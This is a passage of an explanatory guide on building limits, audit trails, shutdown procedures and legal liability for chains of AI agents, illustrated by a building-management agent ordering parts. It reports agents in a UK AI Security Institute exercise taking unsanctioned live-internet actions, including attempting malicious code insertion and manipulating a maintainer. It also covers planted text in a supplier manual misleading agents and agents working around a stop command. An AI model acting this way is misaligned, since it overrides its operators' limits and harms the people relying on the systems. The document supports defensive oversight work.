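No central body can pause every agent on the open web, so each company has to build limits into the systems its own agents use. These limits work even when no one is monitoring the agents. But they only restrict things that software can measure, such as an amount, a rate or a temperature, so an unwise action can still fall within them.

### What each kind of limit stops

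Narrow permissions are the most dependable limit because they apply no matter what the agent has read, but companies often don't take the time to set them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes developers giving agents long-lived API keys because that is often the fastest way to get a trial running. Such a key typically gives access to a whole service, and anyone who copies it can use it. According to the post, even a tightly restricted agent may find a software flaw or a forgotten credential and gain more access.

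A sandbox, or isolated test environment, contains an agent's mistakes only if it blocks actions that affect outside systems. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and the actions also included a campaign to manipulate a project's maintainer into giving approval. The agents didn't need to break out of the environment because it already allowed them to do more than the institute intended.

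NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends limiting agents to a strict list of permitted network connections where possible, routing all necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, and discarding each environment after one use. It also advises developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. The building agent can try out a new program in a sandbox, but it has to leave the sandbox to order a motor.

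The effect of a spending limit depends on which purchases it counts together. With a limit of $400 per order, an agent can still place ten orders of $390 in one night. A daily limit of $400 prevents that in one building, but if a company runs the same agent in 500 buildings and a shared fault affects them all, the agents can spend $200,000 in a day (500 × $400). The company also needs a limit on the agents' combined spending, enforced by a payment system that every agent has to use.

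Rate limits restrict how often an agent can act. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes them easier to apply by requiring requests to remote servers to carry the operation and the tool's name in a label outside the message. A gateway can therefore limit an ordering tool to one call an hour without reading the orders. This doesn't limit the size of each order, so a single call could still order 12 motors.

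A delay gives people time to catch a mistake. If the purchasing system holds routine night-time orders until 9 a.m., the manager can cancel a wrong one at no cost. The delay only helps if somebody checks the held orders, and it doesn't suit parts that have to leave the warehouse at dawn.

An automatic pause stops an agent when a measurement crosses a threshold, such as three orders for the same part in a day. The futures exchange could safely pause trading for five seconds in 2010, but pausing an agent that manages a building may be harmful if the cooling depends on it. A slow error, such as a setting that rises by a tenth of a degree each week, may never trigger the pause.

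### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

An action is reversible in practice only if somebody can undo it before the damage is done. Suppose a changed setting stops the cooling in a medicine store, which becomes too warm after 40 minutes. If the alarm system checks the temperature every 10 minutes and an engineer needs 45 minutes to arrive, the response can take 55 minutes, by which time changing the setting back would not prevent the damage.

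| Type of action | Example in the building | Suitable safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little harm, easy to undo | Setting an office to 24 degrees | A fixed range and a limit on changes per hour | The agent relies on a faulty sensor |
| Little harm, hard to undo | Buying a $15 air filter that can't go back | A daily spending limit and a list of approved suppliers | The agent wastes a little money every day |
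| Serious harm, easy to undo for a short time | Changing the cooling in the medicine store | A separate sensor that triggers a return to the last safe setting | The separate sensor fails too |
| Serious harm, hard to undo | Paying a new supplier $9,000 for a compressor | No payment tool, or approval by a person | The person approves it without checking |

The $380 fan motor is a borderline case. The company can probably return it, so for most offices it would be enough to require an approved supplier and hold the order until morning. If the failing unit also cools the medicine store, waiting could be the more dangerous choice, and it would be better to wake an engineer.

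The company should also sort actions by their combined effect. One unnecessary filter wastes only $15, but 500 agents each buying one daily would waste $7,500 a day.

### What a usable record contains

If an agent logs in with a manager's credentials and orders the wrong motor, the log may show only the manager's name next to the order. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warns that investigators then can't tell whether the person or the agent acted. A useful record distinguishes the person's actions from the agent's and includes several other details.

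| Question | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked, and for what? | The facilities manager: "Keep floor 3 usable until Monday" |
| Which agent acted? | The purchasing agent, with its software version and model |
| Under what authority? | A token for one FM-220 motor from one supplier, valid until 2:30 a.m. |
| What did the agent do? | It ordered one motor for $380 |
| Which request led to this one? | The building agent's request at 2:11 a.m. |

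The software version matters because an agent can keep its name while its owner changes the model behind it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model. Systems would check that identity at every critical operation. The log would record which version of the agent placed the order.

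A record is also weak evidence if its owner can edit it without being noticed. One remedy is for each entry to include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks every link after it. The owner could still recalculate the whole chain, so somebody else has to keep a copy of the latest hash. Even then, the chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Kang and Diponegoro found that neither MCP nor A2A defines a log of this kind, so companies have to add their own.

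### How a trace identifier works

A trace identifier links the requests that belong to one job. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines the format, and MCP's documentation now fixes the names of the fields that carry it. A request to the ordering server could include this in its metadata:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
}
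```

The first two characters give the format version. The next 32 identify the whole job and normally stay the same from one system to the next. The 16 after that identify this request, and each system that records the job replaces them with its own number before it calls another system. The final "01" means the caller may have recorded the request.

Tracing software uses these numbers to arrange the requests in a tree, so an engineer could follow the order back through the ordering server to the building agent and the alarm. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't create the tree by itself. *Server Context*, the documentation for its Ruby software kit, explains that the kit passes the fields on unchanged and that developers must connect them to a tracing system.

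### Where the trail breaks between companies

The supplier may start a new trace when the order reaches its systems. W3C permits this because a shared identifier could let outsiders link requests that a company wants to keep separate, but asks companies to restart traces as rarely as possible.

The trail also has gaps when companies save money by recording only some of their requests. If three companies each record one request in ten and choose independently, only one job in a thousand (0.1³) has a complete trail. The "01" at the end of the identifier is partly meant to prevent this. It marks requests that the caller recorded, so the supplier can choose to record the same ones. W3C treats the mark as a recommendation, because if suppliers had to follow it, a careless or malicious caller could force them to store huge amounts of data.

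A complete trace doesn't show who authorised an action. W3C forbids personal information in trace fields, so the name of the manager who authorised it has to go in a separate record. An attacker can also forge or reuse a trace identifier, so it is useful evidence of where a request came from, but not proof.

One agent can pass information to another without sending a request that could be traced. For example, a subagent might write a false maintenance step into a work order on Friday, and another agent might read it on Monday. Monday's job will probably have a new identifier, so the work order itself has to record where the step came from.

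A2A has an optional extension that adds identifiers for tracing, but the supplier's logs remain with the supplier. A contract that requires the supplier to keep its logs should therefore also require it to store the identifiers with the logs and hand over both after an incident.

### Stopping an agent leaves its work behind

At 2:20 a.m. the manager wakes up, sees what is happening and presses "stop" in the building app. The app ends the building agent's cycle of tool calls, but other things may continue:

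- The supplier's agent is still processing the order.
- The purchasing agent has a token that works until 2:30.
- A scheduled job that the building agent created earlier will set floor 3 to 26 degrees at 6 a.m.
- The controller on floor 3 still has the agent's last setpoint.

The manager has to cancel the work, revoke the credentials and put the equipment into a safe state, because none of these steps accomplishes the others.

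**Cancelling the work.** Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) tells clients to cancel a remote request by closing the connection that would carry the answer. To cancel a request to a server on the same computer, they send a cancellation message instead. The server should stop, but it may ignore the message if it can't cancel the request, and the message may arrive after the work is done. A client may cancel only the requests it sent, so the building agent can't use this message to cancel a call the purchasing agent made.

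For long jobs, an MCP extension lets the server answer a call with a task handle, an identifier that the client later uses to check or cancel the task. That answer completes the original request, so closing the connection no longer stops the task. The July revision also removed the command for listing tasks because, without sessions, servers can't safely determine whose tasks to list. If the building agent's software crashes and loses the handle, it has no standard way to list the tasks still running. The software should therefore save every handle where a failure of the agent can't erase it.

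Cancelled work may also be half done. Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, allows a cancelled request to return a partial result, according to the announcement *Request Cancellation stabilized* (2026). If a tool that controls a building behaved the same way, a cancelled request might leave four of ten floors changed, and somebody would have to check every floor.

**Revoking credentials.** OAuth, the system behind most browser approvals, has a standard way to revoke tokens, but a revoked token may keep working for a while because some servers check only its signature and expiry time, not whether the login service still considers it valid. The purchasing agent could then use its token to place an order at 2:29, nine minutes after the manager revoked the token. Short expiry times limit this problem.

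When an agent exchanges its token for a more limited one under RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, no lasting link is created between the two. Revoking the building agent's token therefore doesn't necessarily revoke the one it obtained for the purchasing agent. The company needs a list of every token that came from the original, including any that a supplier's login service issued.

**Putting the equipment into a safe state.** Equipment can keep following an agent's last command after the agent has stopped. BACnet, a common protocol for building equipment, gives many settings 16 priority slots, and the controller uses the value in the highest-priority slot that is filled. A value stays in its slot until it is cleared. An engineer can override the agent's setpoint by entering a value in the slot for manual operation, which has a higher priority than the slots for most automatic control.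 But if the engineer later clears the manual slot and the agent's slot is still filled, the agent's setpoint takes effect again.

Turning equipment off is often the wrong way to make it safe when the AI controlling it stops. The offices can go back to their ordinary timetable, but the medicine store still needs cooling. Somebody has to decide in advance what should happen in each room. Google's engineers planned ahead in a similar way when they prepared conventional rules to take over from their AI.

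The order of these operations matters because if the manager revokes the purchasing agent's only credential first, the agent can no longer log in to the supplier's system to cancel the motor. The company should keep a separate emergency account that can set the equipment, cancel orders and revoke tokens, and no agent should have access to it. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends practising such shutdowns and checking containment before restarting an agent. A practice run could also reveal the forgotten 6 a.m. job.

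### Models that accept shutdown

These controls are easier to use if the model doesn't resist them. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), from the education-technology magazine THE Journal, reports that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

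A building agent that followed the code would stop when the manager told it to and wouldn't create a new job to finish the repair. That would be valuable, but the supplier's agent may run on another company's model with different rules. The code also can't clear a setpoint or revoke a token that the agent has already passed on.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task.

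Comparing agents to employees is useful because companies already know how to limit employees they trust. For example, an employee who chooses a supplier often can't also approve the payment. But splitting those two jobs between two agents provides little protection if both run on the same model and the same planted text can mislead both. Also, one agent can work in 500 buildings at once, and fear of losing a job doesn't restrain it as it does most employees.

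### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the UK law firm Lewis Silkin, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the change covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14.

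Article 14 requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". If the building agent were a high-risk system, a button that stopped it but left a dangerous setpoint in place would not meet this requirement. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action.

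An agent that cools an ordinary office probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and AI that assigns work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. The building agent could become high-risk if its owner also let it choose repair engineers by judging how each had behaved on earlier jobs. The owner would then have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

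Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that software makes about a person without human involvement, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents or when a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

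Changing an office's temperature wouldn't normally trigger this right, but rejecting somebody's application for a flat could. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply when one company's agent scores a tenant and another company's agent rejects the application. Adding a final reviewer who always accepts the score wouldn't necessarily avoid the rule, even if that reviewer is a person.

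### US standards for agents

Following NIST's work on agents is voluntary. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry standards, open protocols and research into how agents prove their identity. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

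There is no finished federal standard yet for stopping a chain of agents. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidance on protecting access tokens. Its practical guidance on agent identity was still only planned in August. A draft list of attacks on agents and defences against them is open for comment until 18 December.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that use them. The agencies ask companies to report "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around its operator's limits. An unauthorised payment could qualify. Obeying an attacker's text in a supplier's manual would not, because that is an instructed action under the guidance. Companies that track only control incidents would therefore miss some of the most likely attacks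 on a purchasing agent.

### Who is answerable when several agents contribute

Suppose an attacker's text in the supplier's manual leads the building agent to overload the failing cooling unit. The unit breaks down, and a clinic on floor 3 loses medicines worth $60,000. The attacker is to blame but may never be found. The others who might be held responsible are the building's owner, the company that sold the agent, the developer of its model and the parts supplier.

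One answer is that whoever deploys an agent should be responsible for what it does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Under this approach, the clinic would know whom to claim from, and the building's owner would have a reason to limit the agent. But the owner could have to pay for a flaw in a model it could not inspect.

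Another answer is to place the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That might be the supplier, if it left its website unprotected, or the agent's seller, if it let text from a manual change the temperature. This gives each company a reason to fix its own part of the chain. But someone must work out what happened, which is hard when each company's records cover only its own systems.

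Product liability offers a third approach. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A court can also presume that a product was defective if its maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, so failing to keep a log could count against a company. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a patient harmed by the spoiled medicines could use it, but the clinic couldn't use it to recover the $60,000.

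Some people have suggested making the agent itself responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. An agent has no money of its own, so this would help the clinic only if somebody had to insure the agent. But the law can require a company to buy insurance without treating its software as a person.

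It is probably fairest to let an outsider such as the clinic claim from the building's owner, who can then recover a share from the other companies. The owner could agree those shares with its regular suppliers in advance. Without a contract, the owner would need a record showing that the false step came from the supplier's manual and that the agent's software had accepted it.
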